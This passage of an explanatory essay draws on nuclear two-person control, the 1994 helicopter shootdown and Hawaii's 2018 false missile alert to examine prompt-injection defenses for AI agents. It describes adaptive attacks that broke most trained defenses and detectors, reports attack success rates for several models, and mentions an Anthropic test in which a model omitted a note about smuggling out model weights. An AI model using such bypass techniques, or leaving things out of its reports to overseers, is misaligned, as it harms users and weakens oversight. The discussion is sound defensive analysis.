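These minutes matter most under a policy of launch on warning, also called launch under attack. A country with this policy is prepared to fire its missiles after its sensors report an attack but before any enemy warhead has exploded. The purpose is to use land-based missiles before the enemy destroys them, and to give orders while the people and radio links that carry them still exist. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, argues that adding this option to American war plans in the late 1970s weakened an older safeguard. Planners had previously expected to wait for confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already occurred.

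Under such a plan the president still has the sole right to order a launch, but has little to base the decision on except the warning, and too little time to question it. Officers have prepared the options beforehand, and a ten-minute delay may amount to a decision not to use the missiles at all. The president's approval is then much like the SAC controller's order to start the engines, because the rules make it hard to withhold once the display shows an attack, but missiles can't be recalled after launch. Safeguards further down, such as the two-person rule for launch crews, would not prevent a launch on a false warning, since the crews would be carrying out a valid order.

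A few days after the June alarms, Odom, who worked in the White House, compared the American war plan in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* to the German and Russian plans of 1914, which nobody could reverse once they had begun. He wanted forces and command posts that could "ride out very large attacks", so that the president could respond at a time of the government's choosing and "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". Kimball argues that the United States and Russia can already wait, because enough of their weapons would survive even a massive attack to make retaliation devastating. In 1980 the weak point was command, since surviving submarines would be little use if nobody was left to send them orders. Odom expected any outside investigation to find it doubtful that the nation's leaders would survive a Soviet strike on their communications.

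The Soviet military addressed this weakness in the 1980s by building Perimeter, a semi-automatic system. If nuclear weapons were exploding and contact with the political and military leadership had been lost, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles in their silos. Such a system can make it safer to wait, because leaders who trust it do not have to fire on a satellite report alone, and nuclear explosions are far harder to mistake than a number on a screen. It does this by fixing in advance which information will trigger a launch. Blair was uneasy when he learned of Perimeter because it left the launch orders to so few people and so much automation.

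## Two-person control and the Hawaii missile alert of 2018

The NORAD alarms tested the channel that carries information about an attack. The authority to use a nuclear weapon passes through a separate channel, which the US military protects largely by preventing anyone from acting alone. Hawaii's emergency managers had no such safeguard for public alerts in January 2018, when one officer warned the whole state of an incoming missile.

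### Two people who can catch each other

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) requires at least two authorized people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or one of its critical components, a rule called the two-person concept. Both people must know the safety requirements of the task, have completed the training, and belong to a program that continuously evaluates their reliability. Each must also be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". A cook would not qualify as the second person alongside a weapons mechanic, for example, because the mechanic could sabotage a bomb without the cook noticing.

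Under other rules, two people who hold only interim certification cannot form a team, and the guard who controls the entrance cannot pair up with someone inside. A violation occurs as soon as a lone person has been close enough for long enough to tamper, whether or not they did. In a group of three, one member may go alone into a lavatory inside the restricted area if it gives no access to the weapon.

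The U.S. Air Force now has a more modest aim for two-person control. In its *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), the aim was to ensure that a lone individual "cannot" perform a wrong act. In the 2020 instruction that replaced it, the aim is to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act.

Two people can also conspire, so for some components the Air Force uses split handling, which keeps any one person or two-person team from accessing the entire launch function.

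### A launch order at a Minuteman site

Minuteman missiles stand in silos across the northern Great Plains. Two officers at a time staff each underground launch control center, and five centers form a squadron that shares control of fifty missiles. The exact procedures are secret, but former officers have described the outline:

1. A launch order arrives as a short coded message. Both officers write it down and decode it, and they compare results.
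2. They open a safe with two locks. Each officer knows the combination to only one of them.
3. The safe holds two launch keys and a set of sealed codes. The officers break the seal on the relevant code and compare it with the characters in the message. A match shows that the sender had the corresponding code.
4. They enter an unlocking code, which came with the order, so that the missiles will accept a launch command.
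5. Each officer puts a key into a switch, and they turn the keys together.
6. This counts as one vote for launch. A crew in a second center normally has to vote too, and a crew that thinks the first vote is unauthorized can send a command to block it.

The distance between the two key switches enforces the fifth step. In American silos, they are farther apart than one person can reach in the time allowed (Wellerstein, 2018, *Two-man rule*). The sixth step protects against a pair of officers who have got through the first five. But once two crews have voted to launch, the remaining three cannot stop the launch by refusing to turn their keys.

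### Permissive action links

Two-person control does little against two people who agree to do wrong, or against a thief who has taken the weapon from both of them. The permissive action link is meant for these cases. It is a device that prevents anyone from arming or launching a weapon until they enter the correct code. The people who guard and maintain the weapon receive the code only when higher command releases the weapon for use. The unlocking code in the fourth step above does a similar job for Minuteman.

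Possessing the weapon therefore gives no authority to use it. The inbox assistant, by contrast, holds the user's authority over the bank account all day, including while it reads strangers' mail. If the assistant had the equivalent of a permissive action link, it could not make any payment until the user released a code for that payment.

The Air Force applies a related idea to the electronics. Its "unique signal" operates only one critical function, and the receiver can distinguish it from every other signal in the system, including accidental ones. NORAD's old filler message lacked this protection, because one faulty chip could turn it into an attack warning.

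### Genuine orders and mistaken ones

All these measures check that an order came from someone entitled to give it and that nobody carries it out alone, but not whether the order is wise or the warning that prompted it is true.

The president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Advisers may join a conference call if there is time, but the president does not need their agreement. An officer confirms the president's identity with a code from a card the president carries, and the Pentagon then sends the order to the crews. Two-person control therefore starts only after the president has decided. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a Minuteman launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

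The Air Force treats targets similarly. In safety design, it considers targeting data "valid upon receipt" if they arrive through national command channels, so trust depends entirely on the channel, as it does with an integrity label. The weapon system must protect the data from then on, but designers need not provide a way to check whether the target makes sense.

There is a good argument for this arrangement. An underground crew has no satellite data and does not know what the president has considered, so its opinion of the order would add little. If every crew could refuse orders it thought unwise, an enemy might also doubt that the United States would retaliate. But, as with launch on warning, none of the checks lower down will catch a mistake made at the top.

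### How much a second checker adds

The usual case for a second checker is that the two checkers' error rates multiply. Suppose two people must approve an action, and each wrongly approves 1% of bad actions. If their errors are independent, both will approve one bad action in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001).

Now suppose that a tenth of each person's errors come from a cause that affects both of them, such as a misleading message that both have read. The shared cause makes them fail together in 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of cases. Their other errors, at 0.9% each, coincide by chance in 0.009² = 0.000081 of cases. The total is about 0.00108, or once in 925 cases, which is 11 times as often as before. If *p* is each checker's error rate and β is the share of errors that have a common cause, then approximately

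P(both fail) = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

With *p* at 1%, and a third checker who is exposed to the same common cause, the results are as follows.

| Share of errors with a common cause | Two checkers all fail | Three checkers all fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,904 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |

These error rates are invented, and nobody knows the real value of β for a missile crew, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Once a tenth of the errors are shared, a third checker makes almost no difference, because more than nine-tenths of the joint failures come from the shared cause. Giving the second checker a different source of information would help much more, such as the direct sensor feeds that helped the officers at SAC.

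Requiring a second person's approval also raises the chance of blocking a good action. If two people must both approve, and each independently refuses a good action 1% of the time, it will be blocked about 2% of the time (1 − 0.99²). Failing to warn the public of a real missile could matter as much as a false alarm.

### Sagan's three problems with redundancy

After the September 11 attacks, many experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) gave three reasons why more guards could make the sites less secure.

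One is the common-cause failure, which Sagan calls a common-mode error, where an added component introduces a fault that brings down all the others. In Sagan's example, which Ghaffarzadegan explains in *How a System Backfires*, a second engine can keep an aircraft flying if the first one stops. Each further engine makes it less likely that all of them will stop, but more likely that at least one will catch fire and destroy the plane. Similarly, each additional guard makes it more likely that at least one is an insider working for the attackers. According to Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

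Sagan's next reason is shirking, in which people take less care when they believe others will do the job. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that this contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which apparently had switches installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews, and Norman thinks fewer reviewers might have had a better chance of finding the error. In the calculation above, shirking would raise *p*, each checker's error rate, when a second checker was added.

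The remaining problem is overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they feel safer. Norman's example is a machine with a backup limit detector, whose operators go past the first limit because they expect the backup to catch any problem. Norman himself adds that the most dedicated workers defeat safeguards that get in the way of the work. They prop open locked doors with wastebaskets and write down passwords that are too long to remember.

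When Ghaffarzadegan simulated a guard force using Sagan's assumptions, security rose at first and then fell because of infiltration by insiders. Shirking made the fall worse. Overcompensation did not cause a fall by itself, but it let an insider cause one easily. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is coherent, but not that real guards behave this way, because Ghaffarzadegan had little data on them and built Sagan's assumptions into the model.

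### Bunn's reply

Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security at Harvard, accepts that guards affect one another's performance. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) adds to Sagan's list, suggesting that a site rushing to expand its force may overwork its guards, skimp on background checks or hold down pay. But Bunn objects that nobody has measured how strong any of these effects are, and the conclusion depends on their strength.

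Bunn demonstrates this with Sagan's own illustration of shirking. One guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everybody's effectiveness. With six guards, individual effectiveness is zero. Bunn changes the subtraction to a multiplication, so that each additional guard leaves the others with 85% of the effectiveness they had, or in a milder version 95%. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, then *n* guards who are each effective with probability *e* succeed with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which gives these figures for the whole force:

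| Guards | Subtract 15 points each time | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In the first column, a site should stop at two guards, while in the last it should keep hiring until the gains no longer justify the cost. Bunn finds multiplication more plausible because many sites around the world employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently don't think a sixth guard makes the other five useless.

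More guards can also make each one more effective. Guards at some American power plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to lose. A force that expected to win would be more likely to fight. If three attackers face five guards, one traitor among the guards may decide the outcome, but probably not if there are twenty guards. A small force may also lack enough people for a two-person rule at the most sensitive posts. Bunn reverses Sagan's argument about insiders here, because although a larger force recruits more potential traitors, it can also make sure that none of them is ever alone.

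Bunn proposes to settle the matter with data from mock attacks, which American nuclear sites already stage with equipment similar to laser tag gear. He concedes that these exercises may hide shirking, because guards will pay attention when they know they are being tested.

The second guard improves matters in every column of the table, even under Sagan's pessimistic assumption. In a particular case of two-person control, whether the second person helps depends on whether they check for themselves and speak up.

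### The wingman's silence

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq. Two US Army Black Hawk helicopters were already in the zone, carrying military officers from four countries, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser. The F-15 pilots mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot both down, killing all 26 people on board. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), which reviewed the Air Force's investigation for Congress, describes several points at which someone other than the pilots could have prevented the shootdown.

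An AWACS plane, which carries a large radar and a crew of air controllers, was supervising flights in the zone. Its crew knew that the Black Hawks were in the area, but the F-15 pilots did not. The pilots twice reported unknown radar contacts to the AWACS, but the crew did not tell them about friendly helicopters. The pilots also got no usable reply from the electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft, and a later Air Force analysis could not establish why.

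The pilots then tried to identify the helicopters by eye. Each made a single pass, at a speed, height and distance that made them unlikely to see the markings. The lead pilot decided that the helicopters were Iraqi Hinds and asked the wingman to confirm. The wingman could not identify them but did not say so. The lead pilot shot down one helicopter and told the wingman to shoot down the other.

This looks like shirking as Sagan describes it. The wingman could rely on the lead pilot's identification, and the lead pilot could take the lack of an objection as agreement. Several people on the AWACS shared the work of tracking and identifying aircraft, and each could assume that someone else had passed on what they all knew. But GAO doesn't offer this diagnosis, and some of its evidence suggests other causes. Officials of the operation told GAO that F-15 pilots there had been poorly disciplined,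 and one thought that a rivalry with the F-16 pilots might have made them rush to shoot. The two pilots' errors also had a common cause, since both looked from a fast jet that was too far away, and a more conscientious wingman might have made the same mistake.

One officer on the AWACS, the Airborne Command Element, had the authority to stop the attack. The rules required pilots to report any unidentified aircraft to this officer. The air component's director of operations had repeated the requirement about a week earlier, after F-15 pilots at first ignored an order to break off an intercept. On 14 April, the pilots did not make this report. The Air Force's investigators gave this little weight because they believed the officer already knew about the intercept. If they were right, the officer knew the attack was developing and did not intervene.

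This pair would not have met the two-person concept for nuclear weapons, because the wingman was in no position to detect the lead pilot's error. The procedure also allowed silence to count as approval. If the wingman had been required to identify the aircraft before anyone fired, the lead pilot would at least have learned that the wingman had no opinion of his own.

### "This is not a drill"

Hawaii's Emergency Management Agency could send warnings to every phone, radio and television in the state. In 2017 it began practicing for a missile attack. Each drill began with a call from a warning officer pretending to be US Pacific Command, the military headquarters that would report a real missile, and ended with a test message that was supposed to go no farther than a federal computer gateway. The agency often ran these drills without telling the officers in advance.

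*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents what the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, found had gone wrong. On 13 January 2018, the night supervisor decided to hold a surprise drill during the eight o'clock shift change because that was a difficult time to respond. The incoming supervisor thought the drill was only for the departing officers and was not in the right place to supervise the new ones.

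At 8:05 the night supervisor called the day officers and played a recording, which three of them heard over a speakerphone. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but in between, contrary to the agency's script, it used the wording for a real alert, including "this is not a drill". The officer at the alert terminal later wrote that they heard that sentence but not the word "exercise", and believed the threat was real. The officer chose the live missile alert from a menu that listed live and test messages together. The software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The officer clicked yes, and the alert went out at 8:07.

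The supervisor had marked the recording as an exercise with words before and after it in the same stream, much as developers mark off untrusted text in a prompt. The officer missed the markers and acted on the message between them. A Minuteman crew checks a launch order against its sealed codes, but Wiley describes no similar step in which the officers checked that the caller was Pacific Command. A hoaxer with a similar recording might also have set off an alert.

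The alert software used the same screens, login, and confirmation question for tests and live alerts, and it did not show the text of the message again before sending. The FCC found that the industry more commonly puts live alerts behind a separate login or in a separate program, and that other products distinguish tests with colors or watermarks. The Air Force similarly requires that its training seals be easy to tell from the ones it puts on real weapons.

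Wireless carriers and broadcasters could not stop the alert, because neither the wireless nor the broadcast alert system gives them any discretion to question a message. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) told a Senate committee that the four national wireless carriers received the alert and sent it on within seconds. Most broadcasters did the same. A few had not set their equipment to forward such alerts automatically. The planned remedy was to change that setting, which would make the next alert spread further whether it was true or false.

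The agency found out at 8:08, when the officer's own phone sounded the alert. By 8:10 its director had told the governor that the alert was false and Pacific Command that there was no missile, which Pacific Command already knew. Telling the public took much longer. At 8:12 the agency cancelled further transmission, but this did not remove the alert from people's phones or send an all clear. The agency posted a correction on Facebook and Twitter at 8:20. Governor David Ige shared it at 8:24, and later explained the delay by saying he had not known his Twitter password.

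Staff did not meet to discuss sending a correction through the alert systems themselves until 8:27. They were unsure which category of message to use, so they telephoned the Federal Emergency Management Agency, reached it on the second attempt, and had an answer within 45 seconds. A manager then logged in and wrote the correction, which went out at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. The agency had prepared a template for a missile attack, which staff could send with a few clicks, but none for retracting a false alarm.

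### Would a second officer have helped?

McGinnis told the senators that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, because only the sender thought the missile was real. The other officers reported that they had heard the word "exercise" and understood what it meant, so McGinnis is probably right. Everybody in the room heard the recording, so it could have misled a second officer too, but it misled only the sender.

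That was partly luck. A common cause can make two-person control much weaker without misleading everyone, because it raises everyone's chance of error at the same moment. Suppose, for illustration only, that a recording like this one misleads a third of the officers who hear it. Two officers who judged it separately would then both be misled one time in nine. That is much better than one in three, but far worse than the one in 10,000 that two careful people might expect on an ordinary day. The officers also might not judge separately. If the officer at the terminal had announced that a missile was coming, a colleague with a few minutes to act and a fading memory of the recording might have deferred, as the wingman did. The other officers also gave their accounts after the event, when everyone knew that there had been no missile.

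There is some doubt about what the sender believed. The officer refused to speak to the FCC, which had only the officer's written statement, relayed by the agency. The FCC could not rule out that the officer had known it was a drill and picked the wrong item from the menu. In that case, a second officer would have helped only by noticing which message was selected. The confirmation question was the same for tests and live alerts and did not display the message text, so two people could have approved the wrong message as easily as one.

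The agency now requires two certified officers to sign in and validate every alert and test. It also wrote a template for correcting false alerts, asked its software supplier to separate tests from live messages more clearly, and suspended missile drills until it had finished its own investigation. The FCC's recommendation, as McGinnis previewed it, more specifically called for the second person to validate the content of the message before it goes out. AP's *Hawaii's false missile alert leads to new recommendations* reports that the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security wanted alert software to include a preview of the message. Without a preview, the second person has little content to validate. The FCC also advised Hawaii to leave "This is not a drill" out of future tests, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Botched missile alert inspires broad FCC recommendations*.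 That would remove the common cause, which the calculation above suggests is more useful than adding a third reviewer.

Applying the two-person rule to tests gives officers practice at working in pairs, but it also gets them used to approving harmless messages. Designers of approval prompts in AI products face the same problem. If supervisors come to rely on the second person's approval, they may also feel free to run more realistic drills, which would be overcompensation in Sagan's sense.

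A second officer would be most useful with information from a source other than the speakerphone. Pacific Command knew that there was no missile, and an officer who called it back on a known number could have learned this before anyone sent the alert. The call might have taken a minute or two of the roughly twenty that a missile from North Korea would take to arrive. The officer would have to call before the alert went out, because soon afterwards so many people were calling the agency that some could not get through.

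## Training models to tell data from instructions

In Hawaii, the officers who heard the word "exercise" around the missile warning knew it was a drill. Developers have tried to train language models to recognize similar markers around untrusted data and to treat the text between them only as information. A model that always did this would enforce the split by itself, and the inbox assistant could safely read strangers' mail while it had access to the bank account.

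### Rankings, delimiters and preferences

The best-known training methods date from 2024. They use fine-tuning, in which developers further train an existing model on examples chosen for a purpose.

Wallace and colleagues' instruction hierarchy ranks the developer's prompt above the user's request, and the user's request above anything a tool returns. In the training examples, these sources conflict, and the target answer always follows the higher-ranked one. For the inbox assistant, an example might combine a user's request for a summary, an email that orders a payment, and a target answer that only summarizes.

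StruQ, a method by Chen and colleagues, uses special tokens called delimiters to mark where the request and the data begin and end. Fine-tuning teaches the model to follow instructions only in the request block. Software can delete any copy of the delimiters from incoming mail, so a sender can't close the data block early the way the visitor to the online shop closed the SQL quotation. Even so, the model has only learned a tendency to ignore instructions in the data block.

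In preference training, each example pairs an answer that does the user's task with one that obeys the injection. Training makes the first answer more probable relative to the second, so the model also learns what to avoid. Meta SecAlign was trained this way.

### A group of crows

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, measured how well models keep the two apart when nobody is attacking. Their idea is to move a piece of text from the data to the instructions and see how much the output changes. Let *s* be the task, *d* the data, and *x* a probe, which is a short, unrelated question. Write *g*(*s*, *d*) for the probability distribution of the model's outputs. The separation score is the average of

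*D*( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ),

where *D* measures how far apart two distributions are. The probe is among the data in the first distribution and among the instructions in the second. A model that simply joined its inputs together would give the same outputs in both cases and score zero.

Nobody can calculate this exactly for a real model, because there are too many possible outputs. Zverev and colleagues therefore wrote probes whose answer is one telltale word. In one test, the model must classify the sentiment of a paragraph about a failed product launch, and the paragraph ends by asking what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question instead of treating it as part of the text to classify. Each probe is placed among the instructions in one run and among the data in another. Of the probes the model answers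 when they are among the instructions, the practical score is the share it does not answer when they are among the data.

On 9,160 such tests, nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2%. Even the best one answered more than a quarter of the misplaced questions. GPT-4 scored 20.8%. Within a family of models, the more capable ones tended to do worse, perhaps because weaker models struggle to do two tasks at once. Zverev and colleagues then tried several remedies, with these average results for the seven open models:

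| Remedy | Separation score | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| Best hand-written prompt | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| Prompt found by automatic search | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Preference training | 95.5% | 50.0% |

Preference training raised Llama 2's separation score from 44.3% to 93.3%, but its utility fell from 83.3% to 16.5%. Utility here is the share of probes the model answers when they are among the instructions, where it should answer them. The model may have learned to ignore extra questions wherever they appeared, rather than check where they came from.

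GPT-4 did much better with a good prompt, reaching 95.3% separation and 96.6% utility. But it had helped generate the test items, which may have given it an advantage, and it still answered hundreds of misplaced questions. Zverev and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve the problem and suggested changing the architecture. *ASIDE* (2025) describes one such attempt, which its developers evaluated with the same score.

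### Separate detectors

A detector is a second, usually smaller model that reads incoming text and classifies it as safe or unsafe. If it flags an email, for example, the software withholds the email or returns a standard refusal. Developers typically train detectors on a mixture of harmless text and known injections. A detector is easy to add to an existing product because it requires no change to the main model.

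Other detectors check a model's behavior for signs that it is following instructions in the data. DataSentinel gives a model the incoming text and asks it to ignore the text and repeat a secret word. If the model fails to repeat the word, it probably followed an instruction in the text instead. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, an instruction in the data probably caused it, since the user's request was present in only one run.

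False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight web pages in a million. If a detector caught all eight but also flagged a hypothetical 1% of harmless pages, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 1,250 would be real. Any detector that screens ordinary web pages faces this imbalance between harmless pages and pages with injections.

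### Twelve defenses under attack

Researchers had tested most of these defenses on fixed sets of known attacks and reported attack success rates near zero. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve of them with adaptive attacks. Ten were meant to stop prompt injections, and two were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output.

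| Defense | Method | Success of adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | Markers explained in the prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | User's request repeated after the data | Above 95% |
| RPO (jailbreaks) | Automatically optimized prompt | 98% |
| StruQ | Training with delimiters | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Preference training | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | Training on attacks | 100% |
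| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detectors | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret word | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Second run | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defense |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against Meta SecAlign and as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Narisetty and colleagues cite two other teams whose adaptive attacks also broke StruQ and Meta SecAlign's forerunner, SecAlign. The instruction hierarchy did badly even without an adaptive attacker. On GPT-4o mini, existing attacks scored 0.68 and 0.75 on two benchmarks, where 1 means complete success.

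A rate of 96% means that the attackers' search eventually found a working text in 96% of tests, not that a single hostile email has a 96% chance of working. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a large computing budget and feedback from the target, including the detectors' confidence scores. A criminal who sends one message to a stranger's assistant gets no such feedback. But if the assistant is a commercial product, the criminal can open an account, practice on a private copy, and send only the text that worked.

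People were better at this than the automated search. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and compared the two on a selected set of scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

Many of the successful injections looked harmless, so a detector could have caught them only by also flagging much more benign text. Combining several detectors did not solve this problem. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors for blocking unsophisticated attacks, and most injections on the open web are unsophisticated.

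### A hundred attempts on Opus 4.5

Developers of commercial models have kept training them against prompt injection, and some now report how attack success rates rise with repeated attempts. The most often quoted figures are for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63.0% with a hundred. Rates for the competing models GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro were as high as 92%.

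The Opus series comes from a general tool-use benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, although Narisetty and colleagues describe it as results for coding agents. Anthropic writes in the model's system card, its report on pre-release tests, that Gray Swan chose attacks that had already worked against several models, so an ordinary hostile email would presumably succeed less often. The benchmark also includes jailbreaks and injections typed by the user, and the series may cover these as well as attacks hidden in data.

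If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − 0.953ᵏ. That gives 38% for ten attempts, slightly more than Gray Swan measured, and 99% for a hundred, far more than it measured. The likely reason is that some scenarios are harder to attack than others. If the first fifty attempts on a scenario fail, it is probably a hard one, and the next fifty will probably fail too.

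The figures closely fit a simple model in which 63% of scenarios are vulnerable, with a 7.5% chance of success per attack attempt, and attacks never succeed in the other 37%.

| Attempts | Same 4.7% chance everywhere | Two groups | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 34% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 63.0% |

On this model, an attacker would gain almost nothing from further attempts after the first hundred. But the measurements can't distinguish a scenario that never fails from one that fails rarely. If the resistant scenarios had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure per attempt, the total would rise only to 63.4% after a hundred attempts, but to about 86% after 10,000.

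For coding agents, Anthropic used a different test, in which an adaptive attacker had up to 200 attempts to refine an injection. The same attacker also tried agents that operate a computer through its screen. These are the results without additional safeguards, where "thinking" means that the model reasons at length before it acts:

| Model | Coding, 1 attempt | Coding, 200 attempts | Computer use, 1 attempt | Computer use, 200 attempts |
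| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5, with thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Opus 4.5, without | 0.7% | 17.5% | 0.71% | 28.6% |
| Sonnet 4.5, with thinking | 17.7% | 70.0% | 14.2% | 85.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5, without | 29.9% | 87.5% | 28.4% | 85.7% |

Opus 4.5 improved greatly on Sonnet 4.5, which was only slightly older. The failures again seem to be concentrated in a few scenarios. If every attempt had an independent 0.7% chance of success, about 75% of coding scenarios would have had at least one success by the 200th attempt, rather than the observed 17.5%.

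The zeros for computer use are weaker evidence of robustness than they look. Every 200-attempt rate for computer use is a multiple of one-fourteenth, which suggests that Anthropic used only fourteen scenarios. A model vulnerable in 19% of all such scenarios would still pass fourteen randomly chosen ones about one time in twenty.

### Results from 2026

Anthropic planned to develop stronger attacks for the computer-use test because the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 had reached zero. For Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports a rate of 78.6% after 200 attempts in a graphical interface with thinking on, or 57.1% with safeguards. The increase may be due to a more vulnerable model or a stronger attacker. On coding, the rate for Opus 4.6 was 0%.

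In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the same model as Claude Fable 5 with different safeguards, had the lowest attack success rate so far on an injection benchmark by Gray Swan. For coding, Digital Applied (2026) reports a rate of 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The 0.41% is so low that it is probably the share of attempts that succeeded, rather than the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. If so, it should be compared with Opus 4.5's 0.3% and 0.7%, not its 10.0% and 17.5%.

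The strongest results are for Opus 5, from July. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5's browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. On a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is much better evidence than the earlier zero in 14. If these scenarios are representative, a model vulnerable in more than about 2.3% of such scenarios would be unlikely to pass them all.

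It is reasonable to compare two models on the same version of a test, as with Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Most other comparisons are unreasonable because the tests differ in their tools, attackers, safeguards and number of attempts. For example, the 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 63.0% for Opus 4.5 come from different tests, with 15 and 100 attempts respectively. These rates also don't apply to Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced in November, or to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and Google's Gemini 4.

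### Fewer incidents, but no bound

Training has clearly reduced the number of successful attacks without forbidding any type of task. A well-trained assistant can take the amount and account number from the electricity bill and still ignore the newsletter's order to pay $480, whereas the strict split would rule out both payments. Rules enforced outside the model can be more disruptive. When Wang and colleagues tested eight defenses, some of those that controlled the agent's actions tripled its running cost or refused so early that it could not do complex tasks.

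A trained model may also help where nobody can write a rule. A policy gate cannot stop the newsletter's false claim about the electricity company's bank details from reaching the summary, but a model trained to treat such claims as unreliable can warn the user.

Training an agent to disregard untrusted text can also make it leave out information it should report. In simulated tests of early versions of Opus 4.5, Anthropic found two cases in which the model omitted important information. In one, it did not mention a fictional note, apparently from an earlier copy of itself, about how to smuggle out a model's weights. Anthropic thinks its measures against prompt injection caused these omissions, so the measures seem to have weakened the information channel as well as the attacker's influence.

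The main objection to relying on training is that it improves average behavior, while an attacker looks for the worst case. Let *f*(*d*) be the probability that untrusted data *d* makes the agent do what the attacker wants. Training lowers the average of *f* over the examples that developers thought of or generated, but the split requires *f*(*d*) = 0 for every *d*. If one text in a billion worked every time, the average would be negligible, but an attacker who found that text would always succeed. Nasr and colleagues note that image classifiers became meaningfully more robust only when developers searched for new attacks throughout training, and then only against the types of attack they had searched for.

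Narisetty and colleagues report that OpenAI has called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In June 2026, the security researcher Ariel Fogel still called it unsolved and urged companies to limit what an injected agent can do (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Opus 5's results came a month later, but they were measured on only a sample of attacks.

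A low failure rate also doesn't measure how many users one successful attack would affect. Millions of people may use copies of the same model, and Anthropic warns that a single hostile web page could compromise any agent that reads it. The copies share the same weakness, and a detector trained on the same known attacks may share it too.

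## Planning before reading and labelling data by source

Even with good training, the inbox assistant uses the same model to read strangers' mail and to control the payment tool. Developers can instead split the work between two models, so that the one that calls tools never reads the mail. They can also label each value with its source and have software check the labels before every tool call.

### A planner and a reader

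*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an assistant into two models, and later systems build on this division. The planner receives the user's request and may call tools. The reader processes emails, web pages and other untrusted data, but has no tools and can only return text. Willison warns developers that the reader may "go rogue at any moment". A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools, stores their results as named variables and shows the planner only the variable names.

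When the user asks for a summary of today's mail, the assistant works like this:

1. The controller passes the request to the planner.
2. The planner generates a call to fetch the messages. The controller runs it, stores the messages as `MAIL`, and gives the planner only that name.
3. The planner generates an instruction for the reader to summarize `MAIL`.
4. The controller gives the reader the messages, including the hidden order to pay $480, and stores the reader's output as `SUMMARY`.
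5. The planner generates the answer "Here is your summary: `SUMMARY`", and the controller fills in the text on the user's screen.

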